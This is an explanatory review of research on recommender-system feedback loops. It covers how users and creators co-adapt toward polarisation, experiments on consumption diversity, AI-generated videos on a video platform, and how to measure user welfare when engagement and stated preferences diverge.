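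*Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026), a study of a major news platform, found that when the publisher supplied more polarising content, readers spent more time on the site but didn't buy more subscriptions. Around an election, such content reduced subscriptions and made existing subscribers more likely to cancel. The study measured readers' responses and didn't test whether journalists changed what they wrote. Its results suggest that a publisher funded by subscriptions has less to gain from polarising its readers than one that earns money from the time they spend on its site.

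## What happens when users and creators adapt to each other

Dean and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had mostly modelled viewers and creators separately. Models usually hold content fixed while tastes change, or hold tastes fixed while creators compete. On a real platform, both can change at once. A cookery channel may add travel episodes because its viewers like travel, while the viewers grow keener on cookery because they watch the channel. Lin and colleagues put both changes into one model and prove that, under certain conditions, the modelled platform loses almost all its variety.

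### One round of mutual adaptation

As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, a list of numbers of length 1 represents each user's taste, u. Another now represents each creator's style, v, and their agreement is u · v. At each step, the recommender picks one creator for each user at random, using the softmax rule:

probability of creator i = e^(β u · v_i) / Σ e^(β u · v_k)

where the sum covers all creators and a larger β favours close matches more strongly. Take the earlier user at (0.8, 0.6), who likes both cookery and travel. The platform has a cookery channel at (1, 0), a travel channel at (0, 1) and a channel at (−1, 0) that makes fun of food lovers. If β is 1, she sees them 49%, 41% and 10% of the time. If β is 5, she sees cookery 73% of the time, travel 27%, and the mocking channel about once in 4,000 recommendations. The probability never reaches zero, however large β is.

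Her taste then changes by biased assimilation, towards content she likes and away from content she dislikes. The creator's style changes to

v + η_c × (average of sign(u · v) × u over everyone who saw her), divided by its own length

where η_c is the creator's rate of change, and the sign is 1 for a viewer who likes her work and −1 for one who dislikes it. She therefore moves towards her fans and away from her critics.

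Suppose the user sees the cookery channel, her rate η_u is 0.2 and the creator's is 0.1. The user moves to (0.848, 0.530), as she did when only she could change. The creator moves to (1.08, 0.06) divided by 1.082, or (0.998, 0.055). Their agreement rises from 0.8 to 0.876, compared with 0.848 when only the user moves. If the recommender keeps pairing them, both converge to about (0.97, 0.24). The user keeps some interest in travel because the creator also moves toward her, whereas she would eventually lose all of it if the creator never changed.

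So mutual adaptation is fairly benign for one user and one creator. The trouble starts when many creators adapt to overlapping audiences.

### Why everyone ends up in one or two groups

Lin and colleagues prove that all users and creators eventually come as close as you like to a single point, or to two exactly opposite points. This holds for any number of people and topics, from almost any starting position. The main condition is that every creator always has at least some minimum chance, p₀, of reaching every user, which the softmax rule guarantees.

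The other conditions limit the speed of change. The user's rate, η_u, must be below one half, and the creator's rate can be at most η_u × L/2. Here L is the smallest effect that liked or disliked content can have on a user, as a fraction of the largest possible effect. The worked example doesn't strictly qualify, because content that a user barely likes has almost no effect on her, so L is zero. But simulations using the same rule polarised nearly every time, and so did simulations with faster creators.

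The first of the proof's three steps shows that nobody leaves the groups once they have formed. A user who sees a creator from her own group moves to a point between her position and the creator's, and a user who sees a creator from the opposite group moves back towards her own group.

Second, from almost any starting position, some finite sequence of recommendations would produce the groups. With a single creator, it is enough to recommend her to everyone, since the users who like her gather around her and the others gather at the opposite point. With more creators, Lin and colleagues use induction. They gather all the users and all but one of the creators into groups, then pair the remaining creator with one user. This user draws the creator towards a group but is pulled away from her own position in the process. They bring the user back and repeat these steps until the last creator has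 joined a group.

Third, because every recommendation has some chance of occurring, so does the whole sequence. Given unlimited time, it will happen.

This result establishes where the model ends up but gives almost no information about how long it takes. In a simulation with 100 users, 50 creators and β = 1, the proof guarantees only a probability of about 10^(−257) that all the users get the required recommendations at a given step. The simulations polarised within 1,000 steps, so there must be much quicker routes than the one in the proof. Lin and colleagues leave the speed as an open question, but it matters a great deal in practice because a platform that takes a century to polarise will have changed its recommender many times before then.

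### Random exposure and the top k

In this model, the random content that platforms add to feeds for exploration gives every creator a chance of reaching every user, which satisfies the theorem's condition.

Suppose half the users are at (0.8, 0.6) and half at (0.6, 0.8), with one cookery creator and one travel creator. If each user sees only the closer creator, the two halves settle at about (0.97, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.97). If everyone sees both creators equally often, the creators adapt in the same way to the same mixed audience, and in large groups everybody ends up near (0.71, 0.71). Each user sees more variety at first, but that variety disappears as the creators become alike.

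Re-ranking feeds to include less similar items doesn't prevent this either, as long as every creator can still reach everyone.

Top-k truncation shows each user only the k creators who match her best. Suppose 50 creators form ten well-separated groups of five, and k is 5. Each user's five best matches are then all in her own group, so creators outside it can't shift her preferences, and the ten groups last forever. In general, n creators can form up to n/k stable groups, rounded down. Lin and colleagues prove that such states exist, but not that a platform will reach them.

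They tested this in simulations with 100 users and 50 creators, representing tastes as lists of ten numbers. The polarisation score is the average absolute value of the agreement between each pair of creators, so a score of 1 means that any two creators are either identical or exactly opposite.

| Creators each user can see (k) | Polarisation score | Variety in one user's recommendations | Average agreement with recommended creators |
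|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The numbers in the top row match what two equal and opposite camps would produce if each user saw the other camp 12% of the time. Most people don't want this kind of variety from a feed. Truncation preserves collective diversity, because creators still differ from one another, but it reduces individual diversity, because each user sees creators who are nearly identical.

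The benefit may also be exaggerated. A score of 0.27 is about what 50 randomly placed creators would get, and some of these creators probably kept their original style only because nobody saw them. In the model, ignored creators cannot give up.

Hiding only what users dislike worked badly. With β at 1, the average distance between creators fell from about 1.4 to 0.13, which means most runs ended with almost everyone in one group. This makes sense because the rule removes the recommendations that push people apart and keeps those that pull them together. A much stricter cut-off, at an agreement of 0.707, reduced the polarisation score to 0.30.

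### What the film data add

Lin and colleagues repeated the simulations with 2,000 users and 2,000 creators, whose starting positions came from a model fitted to MovieLens film ratings. With β at 1, the polarisation score was 1.00 when users could see anything, 0.41 when they could see only their 500 best matches and 0.27 when they could see only their 100 best.

This is a useful check that the result doesn't depend on random starting positions. But the ratings only set the starting point, and the model's equations produced all later movement, so the check isn't evidence that people or creators behave this way.

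In the film simulations, rewarding varied recommendations increased the average distance between creators, a measure of diversity, but it also increased the polarisation score. Creators split into two opposite camps of equal size are far apart on average, even though each camp contains only one kind of content. A platform that tracked only the average distance could therefore mistake polarisation for diversity.

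### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out boredom, which could change the result, since strong boredom kept the user's taste from narrowing in the earlier cookery and travel example. It also leaves out friends, news and other influences from outside the platform. When Lin and colleagues fixed some of the numbers describing each user, to represent traits like age or gender, polarisation was weaker. They suggest this may be one reason real platforms are less polarised than the theorem predicts.

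The model also assumes that nobody joins or leaves the platform. On a real platform, newcomers with varied tastes would keep disturbing the groups, so they might never settle. Platforms often give new creators random exposure, but if this ends once the recommender has enough data on them, the theorem's main condition may fail.

A more basic weakness is that the model ignores audience size, even though creators on real platforms compete for reach. It averages over a creator's viewers, so a creator with one devoted fan has no reason to change, even if a slightly different style would bring her a million viewers. Creators in the model also change after every round of recommendations, whereas a real viewer may watch hundreds of videos before a given creator makes another.

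The idea of an "opposite" taste is also unclear outside politics. Two parties can disagree about everything, but a taste for gardening videos has no obvious opposite.

### Opinions with an anchor

Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, extend this work by adding a social network and a pull back to people's initial opinions, as in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model. On a single topic, a user's next opinion is

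λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × weighted average of her own, her contacts' and the creator's current opinions

where λ measures her stubbornness. Creators follow a similar rule, with their audience in place of contacts and creators.

Suppose a user without contacts starts with an opinion of 0.2 and a creator starts with an opinion of 1. Both have a stubbornness of 0.2, and each gives equal weight to their own current opinion and the other's. They settle at 0.52 and 0.68, closer together but still apart. If the user shifts half of the weight she gave the creator to a friend whose opinion always stays at 0.2, she settles at 0.31 and the creator at 0.54.

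Schüepp and colleagues prove that opinions settle like this whenever each creator's audience stays the same, and that friends have more influence where recommendations have less. The result about friends follows largely from their assumption that the weights add up to one. They also prove that always showing users the closest creator keeps them with that creator and draws them steadily nearer. This proof covers only users without contacts and creators who never change. They rely on simulations for the full loop.

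Their proposed recommender averages the opinions of a user and everyone within d steps of her in the network, then looks for creators close to that average. In simulations with 600 users and 50 creators, setting d = 0, which ignores the network, produced distinct clusters of users around creators. At d = 3 there was much less clustering and satisfaction stayed high, but at d = 6 satisfaction was much lower. They also compared d = 0 with d = 3 in simulations on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, using invented opinions.

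Three steps is unlikely to be the best choice everywhere, since the best number depends on how many people those steps reach. "Satisfaction" here also means only that the content was close to the user's existing opinion, so it excludes any enjoyment of a good argument against that opinion.

### The same loop as a control problem

De Pasquale and colleagues treat the platform as a system to be controlled, where each recommendation affects both current engagement and the future state of users and creators. In one of their examples, opinions run from 0 to 1, and users move a fixed fraction of the way towards the content they see. The recommender shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, so small initial differences grow into extreme ones. If it replaces 20% of recommendations with random content, a user who stays above 0.5 ends up fluctuating around 0.9 instead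 of approaching 1.

Random exposure therefore helps in this example but fails in the model of Lin and colleagues. Several differences between the models could explain this.

| Model | Do creators change? | Effect of content a user disagrees with | Pull back to initial opinion? | Result of broader exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Pushes her away | No | One group or two opposite ones |
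| Schüepp and colleagues | Yes | Draws her closer | Yes | Weaker clusters |
| De Pasquale and colleagues, opinion example | No | Draws her closer | No | Less extreme opinions |

If content always drew users closer and creators also changed, random exposure would tend to make everyone converge in the middle. Schüepp and colleagues would describe this as little clustering, while Lin and colleagues would describe it as a complete loss of diversity. They therefore disagree partly about what counts as a good outcome. A platform worried about political hostility might welcome convergence that would be a disaster for a music service.

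De Pasquale and colleagues also consider creators who leave. In their example, two groups of 100 users prefer a mainstream creator, and a group of ten prefers a niche one. Showing everyone their favourite gives the niche creator 4.8% of all exposure. With 10% of exposure she would be as likely to leave as to stay, but with 4.8% she almost certainly leaves. The ten users valued her at 0.9 and value the best remaining creator at only 0.2.

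Guaranteeing every creator 10% of exposure would give the niche creator a reasonable chance of staying, but it would give the same share to a third creator whom hardly anyone likes. Guaranteeing exposure in proportion to how much users value each creator avoids this. If the guarantee is just large enough to give the niche creator 21 of the 210 recommendations, the unpopular creator is guaranteed less than one recommendation. Creators leaving could also undermine top-k truncation, because those in nobody's top k would probably stop posting.

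Users and creators can adapt to each other without reducing variety. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) describes creators who choose between high and low effort, and viewers who either search for good content or watch whatever comes up. The model has no recommender. When good content becomes common, fewer viewers search, which weakens the reward for effort. Quality then falls until searching is worthwhile again, and these swings shrink over time. With one set of parameter values from the paper, 93% of creators eventually make high-effort content, although fewer than 4% of viewers search for it. But if searching is too much work, or high-effort content isn't sufficiently better than low-effort content, creators stop making high-effort content and viewers stop searching.

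### Fitting a model to a real platform

The first thing to measure is how fast users and creators change. In the worked example, agreement passes 0.99 after six rounds. If both rates of change were a hundred times smaller, it would take about 540 rounds, and boredom, friends or a new hobby might easily matter more than the feedback loop. Dean and colleagues found that most research in this area tries to anticipate or control the effects of recommenders, and much less of it uses data to monitor them.

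To measure how users and creators adapt to each other, a platform would need records of everything each user saw, including what they ignored, and the probability of each recommendation. It would also need to measure tastes separately from clicks, for example by offering people the same menu of videos every few months. Researchers would have to describe both users' choices and creators' work on the same fixed scale of topics, styles and opinions, because retraining can change the meaning of the numbers the platform uses to represent users and creators. A user's numbers could therefore change even if their tastes had stayed the same.

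Even with these records, an outside event such as a World Cup could move users and creators in the same direction without either influencing the other. To separate the effects, the platform could randomly vary which creators users see and measure the users' tastes afterward. It could also give similar creators audiences of equal size but different tastes, and see whose work changes. The records would have to include creators who quit, because leaving them out would make adaptation look more successful than it was.

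Testing the full loop requires a larger experiment, because changing a few users' feeds barely affects what creators make. The platform could choose language communities that have little contact with one another and randomly assign some of them a broader feed for a year or more. Researchers could fit the model to half of the communities and check whether it predicts how tastes and content change in the rest.

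## Whether the loop makes consumption and content more uniform

Experiments on real platforms give much less dramatic results than Lin and colleagues' model, and their findings seem to conflict. Recommendations concentrated people's choices on fewer items in some experiments and spread them across more items in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what they compared the recommender with.

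### Measuring variety

The Gini coefficient describes how unequally people's consumption is divided among items. If people consumed item i x_i times, n is the number of items and x̄ is the average, then

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²x̄)

It is 0 if every item gets the same amount and close to 1 if a few items get nearly everything, so a higher Gini coefficient means less diversity. Entropy runs the other way. If s_c is the share of consumption in category c, entropy is

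−Σ s_c ln(s_c)

One measure of diversity is 0 if everything falls into one category, and highest if every category has an equal share. To compare two users, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number at least one of them has consumed.

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues give a simple example of how these measures can diverge in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. Four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. The table assumes ten plays per user, split equally between A and B after the recommendation.

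| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each user's consumption | 0 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of all consumption together | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Gini coefficient of all consumption together | 0 | 0.5 |
| Jaccard index for any two users | 0 | 1 |

Each user has more variety than before, but all four now consume the same two items, and C and D have lost their audience. Researchers call this combination the diversity paradox. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) used a mathematical model and simulations in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* to show that common recommenders could produce it. A recommender that relies on past sales tends to introduce people to products that are new to them but already popular with others.

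These measures ignore how similar the items are. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, point out that someone who divides her time between two Beatles songs gets the same score as someone who divides it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They instead represent each song as a list of numbers, with similar lists for songs that often appear in the same playlists. A listener's score is how similar, on average, the lists for the songs she plays are to the average of those lists. It is 1 if she plays one song repeatedly, and about 0.71 if she divides her time equally between two songs whose lists have nothing in common.

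### A shop with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017) looked for the paradox in an experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer, reported in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*. The experiment ran for two weeks in August 2013 and covered 1.1 million people and 82,000 products. About a tenth of visitors saw suggestions based on what people who viewed the same product had also viewed. Another tenth saw suggestions based on what people who bought the product had also bought, and the rest saw none.

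Both types of recommendation concentrated total sales. Among visitors who saw suggestions based on purchases, the best-selling product subcategory took 5.6% of sales, compared with 2.2% in the control group. The top five took 14.5% instead of 10%. Within product categories, every statistically significant difference was also towards concentration.

Individual customers did not clearly buy a narrower range of products, and some evidence suggests they explored more. The top five subcategories shared customers with an average of 52 other subcategories, compared with 36 in the control group. For films, individual diversity rose and collective diversity fell, both by statistically significant amounts.

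The evidence is much weaker for individuals than for total sales. Fewer than 17,000 people bought anything, and most bought only one item, so their purchases could not become less varied.

Results also differ between experiments on similar recommenders. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two experiments by Matt and colleagues in an online music store. In the first, collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers chose, made sales more diverse than having no recommendations. In the second, one version made sales less diverse and another had no effect.

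### Personal recommendations and lists of hits

In April 2019, Spotify began showing a row of ten podcasts to about 853,000 subscribers who had never played one on the service. For roughly half of these subscribers, a model chose the podcasts mainly from their music history. The others saw the most popular podcasts among people of their own gender, age group and country.

Holtz and colleagues found that personalisation increased the number of podcasts streamed by 29% over two weeks. Among people who streamed any podcasts, the average entropy of their listening across categories was 11.5% lower with personal recommendations. But listeners differed more from one another, and the Gini coefficient for the top thousand podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642. This is the reverse of the diversity paradox, because each person's listening became less varied while overall listening became more varied.

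Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may be the opposite of Lee and Hosanagar's because the algorithm, setting and measures differed. The comparison group probably matters more. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Spotify compared personal recommendations with a list of hits. In Spotify's comparison group, every German woman in her late twenties, for example, was shown the same ten podcasts, and almost any personal selection will spread listeners more widely than that.

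The fall in individual diversity may also come partly from how podcasts are labelled. Podcast makers can choose several category tags, and the researchers divided each stream equally among them. Someone who plays only one podcast therefore has an entropy of 1.39 if it has four tags and 0 if it has one. If the personal recommendations included more podcasts with only one tag, entropy would fall even if people's interests were just as broad. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from this.

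The experiment also tested only a single set of recommendations. Spotify did not update the row during the two weeks, and it hid the row once a user had streamed or followed a podcast. The effects shrank or disappeared soon after the experiment, so there is little sign that the recommendations changed people's tastes for long.

Anderson and colleagues analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million Spotify listeners in July 2019. For the vast majority of listeners, the songs they heard through Spotify's playlists and radio stations were more alike than the songs they chose themselves. People whose listening became more varied over a year tended to move away from these playlists and stations.

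However, people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for music when they want something different. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not establish cause and effect. They also count playlists made by human editors as algorithmic listening, so the comparison with listeners' own choices includes human recommendations as well as software. Spotify has a commercial reason to investigate further, because listeners with varied habits were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than equally active listeners with narrow habits.

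### Articles from friends and from an algorithm

In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) compared algorithmic recommendations with articles shared by friends on WeChat, a Chinese social media app, in a two-week experiment with over 2.1 million users. A third of the users received articles selected by an algorithm. The others received articles their friends had shared, either with or without signs of the friends' approval. The researchers sorted articles into 60 topics and counted an article as novel if the user had not clicked on any article on its topic in the previous month.

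Articles from friends were about 1.3% more likely to be novel than those the algorithm showed. But the articles people clicked on were 2.8% more likely to be novel in the algorithm's group than in the group that saw friends' articles without signs of approval. Showing those signs raised the novelty of clicked articles by only 0.7%.

The odds that users would click on an article were about half as high if its topic was new to them. The algorithm weakened this preference for familiar topics a little, perhaps because it was better than friends at guessing which new topics a person would enjoy. The algorithm would have appeared to narrow people's reading if only exposure had been measured, and to broaden it if only clicks had been measured.

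The differences are small but may be underestimates, because WeChat filled feeds with the algorithm's choices whenever articles from friends ran out. Novelty is also hard to judge because the average user had clicked on only 12.5 articles in the previous month, so some "novel" topics were probably old interests. The experiment did not test whether users' reading became more alike.

### Two simulated years

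Two weeks is too short to show the effects of many rounds of retraining. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years, starting from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. For each choice, a simulated user picks one of the recommender's 20 suggestions with probability η, the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. Barlacchi and colleagues tested eight recommenders, each retrained monthly, at adoption rates from 0 to 1.

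At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had divided their listening more evenly among artists. Individual diversity changed little on Amazon, but some recommenders greatly reduced collective diversity there. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. SpectralCF and two other recommenders more than doubled the average Jaccard index between customers. On Last.fm, the largest increase in this index was about 15%.

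The difference between recommenders probably depends on how much of the catalogue each one suggests. In tests before the simulation, the three that made Amazon customers most alike recommended between 2% and 7% of the available items, while the other five recommended at least 39%.

Barlacchi and colleagues then looked at how diversity changed from month to month. Individual diversity fell at every adoption rate, and they conclude that the gains from recommendations are illusory. Their results don't support this conclusion, because diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed recommendations. After two years, individual diversity had fallen for all the Last.fm users, but it was still highest among those who relied most on recommendations.

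The simulated users' own choices could explain much of the decline. When a user chose for herself, 80% of the items she considered were either popular overall or ones she had often consumed before. This would tend to narrow her consumption even without a recommender.

The measure may have contributed too, because Barlacchi and colleagues calculate each user's Gini coefficient only over the items she has consumed so far. Suppose a listener always has a 75% chance of playing one artist and a 25% chance of playing another. If her first two plays are one of each, her Gini coefficient is 0. After 40 plays, it will be about 0.25, although her habits have not changed. In the earlier example with four users, this measure would also fail to show the rise in individual diversity, since each user would score 0 before and after.

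On Amazon, purchases became concentrated faster when users followed more recommendations, but this concentration then slowed. This supports the idea that a loop can reduce collective diversity by making customers more alike, and that the effect levels off.

These studies don't support the claim that recommenders generally narrow what individuals consume. On Spotify, personal recommendations reduced variety compared with a list of hits. In the shop, they had no clear effect compared with no recommendations. On WeChat, they slightly increased the novelty of what people read compared with friends' suggestions. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, finds the evidence more consistent with narrower or differentiated exposure than with complete enclosure. Years of use could still have larger effects than these experiments were able to detect.

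### Niches that no broadcaster would serve

A radio station plays one song at a time, so it needs songs that many of its listeners will tolerate. Suppose 500 of its 500,000 listeners love medieval choral music. If it played this music all evening, it would please those 500 and probably lose most of the others. A recommender can play choral music to the 500 and something else to everyone else, so it can support work that would never get a regular place on the radio.

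The Spotify podcast experiment fits this argument, since personal recommendations moved listening away from the biggest shows. Lee and Hosanagar's results partly fit it too, because niche products lost market share but their total sales rose. Suppose recommendations raise a niche product's sales from 100 to 105 and a hit's from 1,000 to 1,200. The niche product's share of the two falls from 9.1% to 8%, but its maker is better off. The evidence that niche sales rose is less certain than the evidence that their market share fell, because Lee and Hosanagar tested the rise by comparing cumulative totals, which overlap heavily.

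A niche creator on a feed may do worse than a niche manufacturer in a shop, because customers can buy more products in total, but users have only so many hours to watch videos. If the hits take a larger share of those hours, less time is usually left for everything else. A creator who gets too little exposure may also give up, as in De Pasquale and colleagues' example.

Broadcasters can be more adventurous than the argument implies. *Follow the guides* (2021) compares listening on a music platform with the songs played by popular French radio stations. The stations usually repeated songs more than the listeners did, but they often played more songs by less popular artists. On the platform, recommendations from algorithms and human editors could affect diversity in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener.

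Music charts suggest that attention has become more concentrated. *Is it getting harder to make a hit?* (2024) examines 65 years of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. The most popular songs now stay on it for longer than ever, while the least successful are replaced more quickly than before. But the chart now includes streams, which count every replay, whereas a record sale counts only once however often the buyer plays it. The most popular songs might therefore last longer on the chart even if listening habits had not changed.

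Recommenders can make users' consumption more or less alike. Personalisation spreads attention more widely than a list of hits does. Recommendations based on what other people bought can concentrate attention, especially if they cover only a small part of the catalogue. The net effect of a modern feed is harder to determine because it replaced a mixture of friends' suggestions, charts, shops and broadcasters, and none of these experiments used that mixture as the comparison.

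### Whether music has become more alike

Even if everyone watches the same few videos, creators may still be making work as varied as ever. Researchers have to compare the content itself to tell whether it has become more uniform, and music offers one of the longest records for that comparison.

*Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà, Corral and colleagues, 2012) found that recordings had become more uniform in timbre, the quality that makes a trumpet sound different from a violin. Pitch sequences had also become more restricted and recordings louder, but many other patterns had been stable for more than fifty years. Personalised feeds were still new in 2012, so they can't have caused most of these changes.

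Hit songs, by contrast, stayed roughly as similar in pitch and rhythm over the decades, while their timbre grew more alike and then more varied again. *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music* (2019) found this by comparing songs on the Hot 100 with others released in the same year.

Charts are also an indirect guide to what musicians make. *The Evolution of Popular Music* (2015) covers only hits because it was meant to trace popular taste. If listeners began choosing more similar songs, hits would become more alike even if musicians still recorded the same range of music. A study of what musicians make would need to include songs that almost nobody heard.

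A study would also have to separate the recommender's influence from other causes. Thousands of musicians may use the same drum sound because it is fashionable or because a cheap program offers it as the default. Musicians also copied hits long before recommenders existed. But recommenders can encourage copying, since a feed shows creators which songs are doing well and may then give imitations more reach.

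Comparing platforms could help separate the effect of a recommendation feed from other causes of uniformity. Suppose one music platform introduces an engagement-ranked feed, and the average similarity of new songs rises from 0.30 to 0.36 over two years. On a similar platform that keeps a chronological feed, it rises from 0.30 to 0.34. Fashion and new tools would probably account for about 0.04 of the increase on the first platform, leaving 0.02 that the feed might have caused. If many musicians upload the same songs to both platforms, the comparison would underestimate the feed's effect.

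### AI-generated videos in the loop

Generative AI could change the mix of content by making bulk production much cheaper. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the Local Life channel of a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. Four of the researchers work for Kuaishou. Between June 2024 and May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the platform's AI tool, and AI-generated videos made up about 30% of uploads.

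The researchers matched 2,497 creators who had recently started using the tool with similar creators who did not use it. Over two months, the AI users typically posted four more videos and received about the same total views. In matched comparisons, the share of viewers who watched past a minimum length was 7.6 percentage points lower for AI videos than for other videos, and the share who finished was 2.7 points lower.

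The recommender partly offset the extra volume. An AI video typically received 59 fewer showings in its first month than a matched video made without the tool. As AI uploads increased, new AI videos also tended to get less exposure, and viewers' average engagement with the channel did not fall. A version of the recommender that relied on all users' responses showed fewer AI videos than one that relied on each individual's.

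This is good evidence that creators can make up for weaker interest in each video by posting more. It is weaker evidence that the tool caused them to post more, because creators who adopted it may already have been planning to. The study also identified AI videos mainly by the platform's own label, although a check suggested that few unlabelled videos were made with other AI tools.

Shi and colleagues measured what people watched, not whether AI videos resembled one another. If AI videos are alike, their effect on variety would depend heavily on how common they become. For example, if two AI videos have an average similarity of 0.5 and any other pair averages 0.2, the average similarity of two randomly chosen videos would be about 0.23 when AI videos make up 30% of uploads and about 0.31 when they make up 60%. Viewers would notice less of this change if the recommender kept giving AI videos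 less exposure.

It is plausible but not established that recommenders make creators' work more uniform. Creators respond to how many people their work reaches, and some models predict that their work will converge, but the music studies found that some homogenisation began long before personalised feeds. The study of AI videos adds evidence that a recommender can limit the reach of a large influx of content that people like less, though it might not do so for similar videos that people enjoy.

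## How to judge welfare when preferences move

A change in the variety of people's listening doesn't show whether a feed has left them better or worse off. Platforms mostly judge how well they serve people by how much people use them. This relies on the idea that what someone chooses shows what she values, which economists call revealed preference.

### The case for trusting use

Revealed preference has more merit than critics of feeds usually admit. A user who spends an hour on YouTube gives up whatever else she could have done with it, whereas she gives up nothing by choosing one survey answer over another. People also misreport what they like, and the wording of a question can sway them, as Ashton and Franklin point out. Users also know things about their own lives that engineers don't. A silly video may be what a nurse wants after a night shift, even if she would never list silly videos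 among her values.

The argument assumes that people choose what they want, that what they want stays the same, and that their choices affect only themselves. Each assumption can fail on a feed.

### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she was hoping someone would take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

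Their model gives a user an impulsive side and a considered side. An item is worth v on average to her considered side until she has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that she still wants more. Each item also costs her W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. With probability p, an item grabs her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next one whether or not she has had enough. If she visits at all, then on average

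session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wants. The second covers the items she watches after she has had enough, each of which lowers her welfare by W and gives her no benefit. If her expected welfare is negative, she stays away. The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and varies only how gripping the items are.

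| Chance that an item grabs her (p) | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement until she deleted the app. It could also get nine items per session by leaving p at zero and raising q to 0.89, so that she stays interested for longer. Her welfare would then be 9 instead of 1. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that even a platform that aims only to make her happy can't use her behaviour during a session to distinguish these cases, although greed can make the problem worse.

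More gripping content can raise welfare in the model. If videos that are more gripping are also better, so that v = 2 + p, welfare rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from zero to 0.55. It then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, where sessions are longest.

Real platforms can observe more than session length. Users differ, and those with better things to do would quit first, so longer sessions combined with a shrinking audience would be a warning sign. A deeper problem is that, in the model, what the user really wants is defined as what their considered side wants. Some people's considered side is too strict, for example if they regard every hour away from work as wasted.

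### What users say about their feeds

Researchers can also ask people what they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The study compared the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each user with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. For every tweet, users said whether they wanted to see others like it.

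Readers slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. The algorithm's selection made them angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and also happier, by 0.12. Twitter's internal tests had found that the same ranking increased the time people spent on the platform. The study suggests that for politics, time spent is a poor guide to what people say they want, though it doesn't support the idea that people dislike algorithmic feeds in general.

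The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one removed much of the remaining hostility without adding content from the reader's own side. The feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, around half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

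A quick rating may also be impulsive. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to put together a news feed for an invented person, hoping to get more considered answers. Participants thought their feeds were more satisfying and of higher quality than one that maximised engagement. Choosing for someone else removes the temptation to click, but it also makes it easy to pick things that seem good for that person but that you wouldn't want to read yourself. The study left out people whose engagement already matched what they said they wanted, so it can't show how common the mismatch is.

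### Why X showed people posts that irritated them

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of such a mismatch. The researchers surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A browser extension recorded posts from their For You and Following feeds, and an AI model scored the values each post expressed. Posts from accounts people followed generally matched their values, while posts the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them.

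The likely reason is that when people argued with a post, X showed them more posts like it. The researchers tracked what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the posts people liked or reposted generally fitted their values, but those they replied to fitted less well. On average, the posts Democrats replied to conflicted slightly with their values.

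Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but X weighted them heavily. For a user whose other interactions were all likes, replies would make up 42% of the weighted total under X's August 2026 weights.

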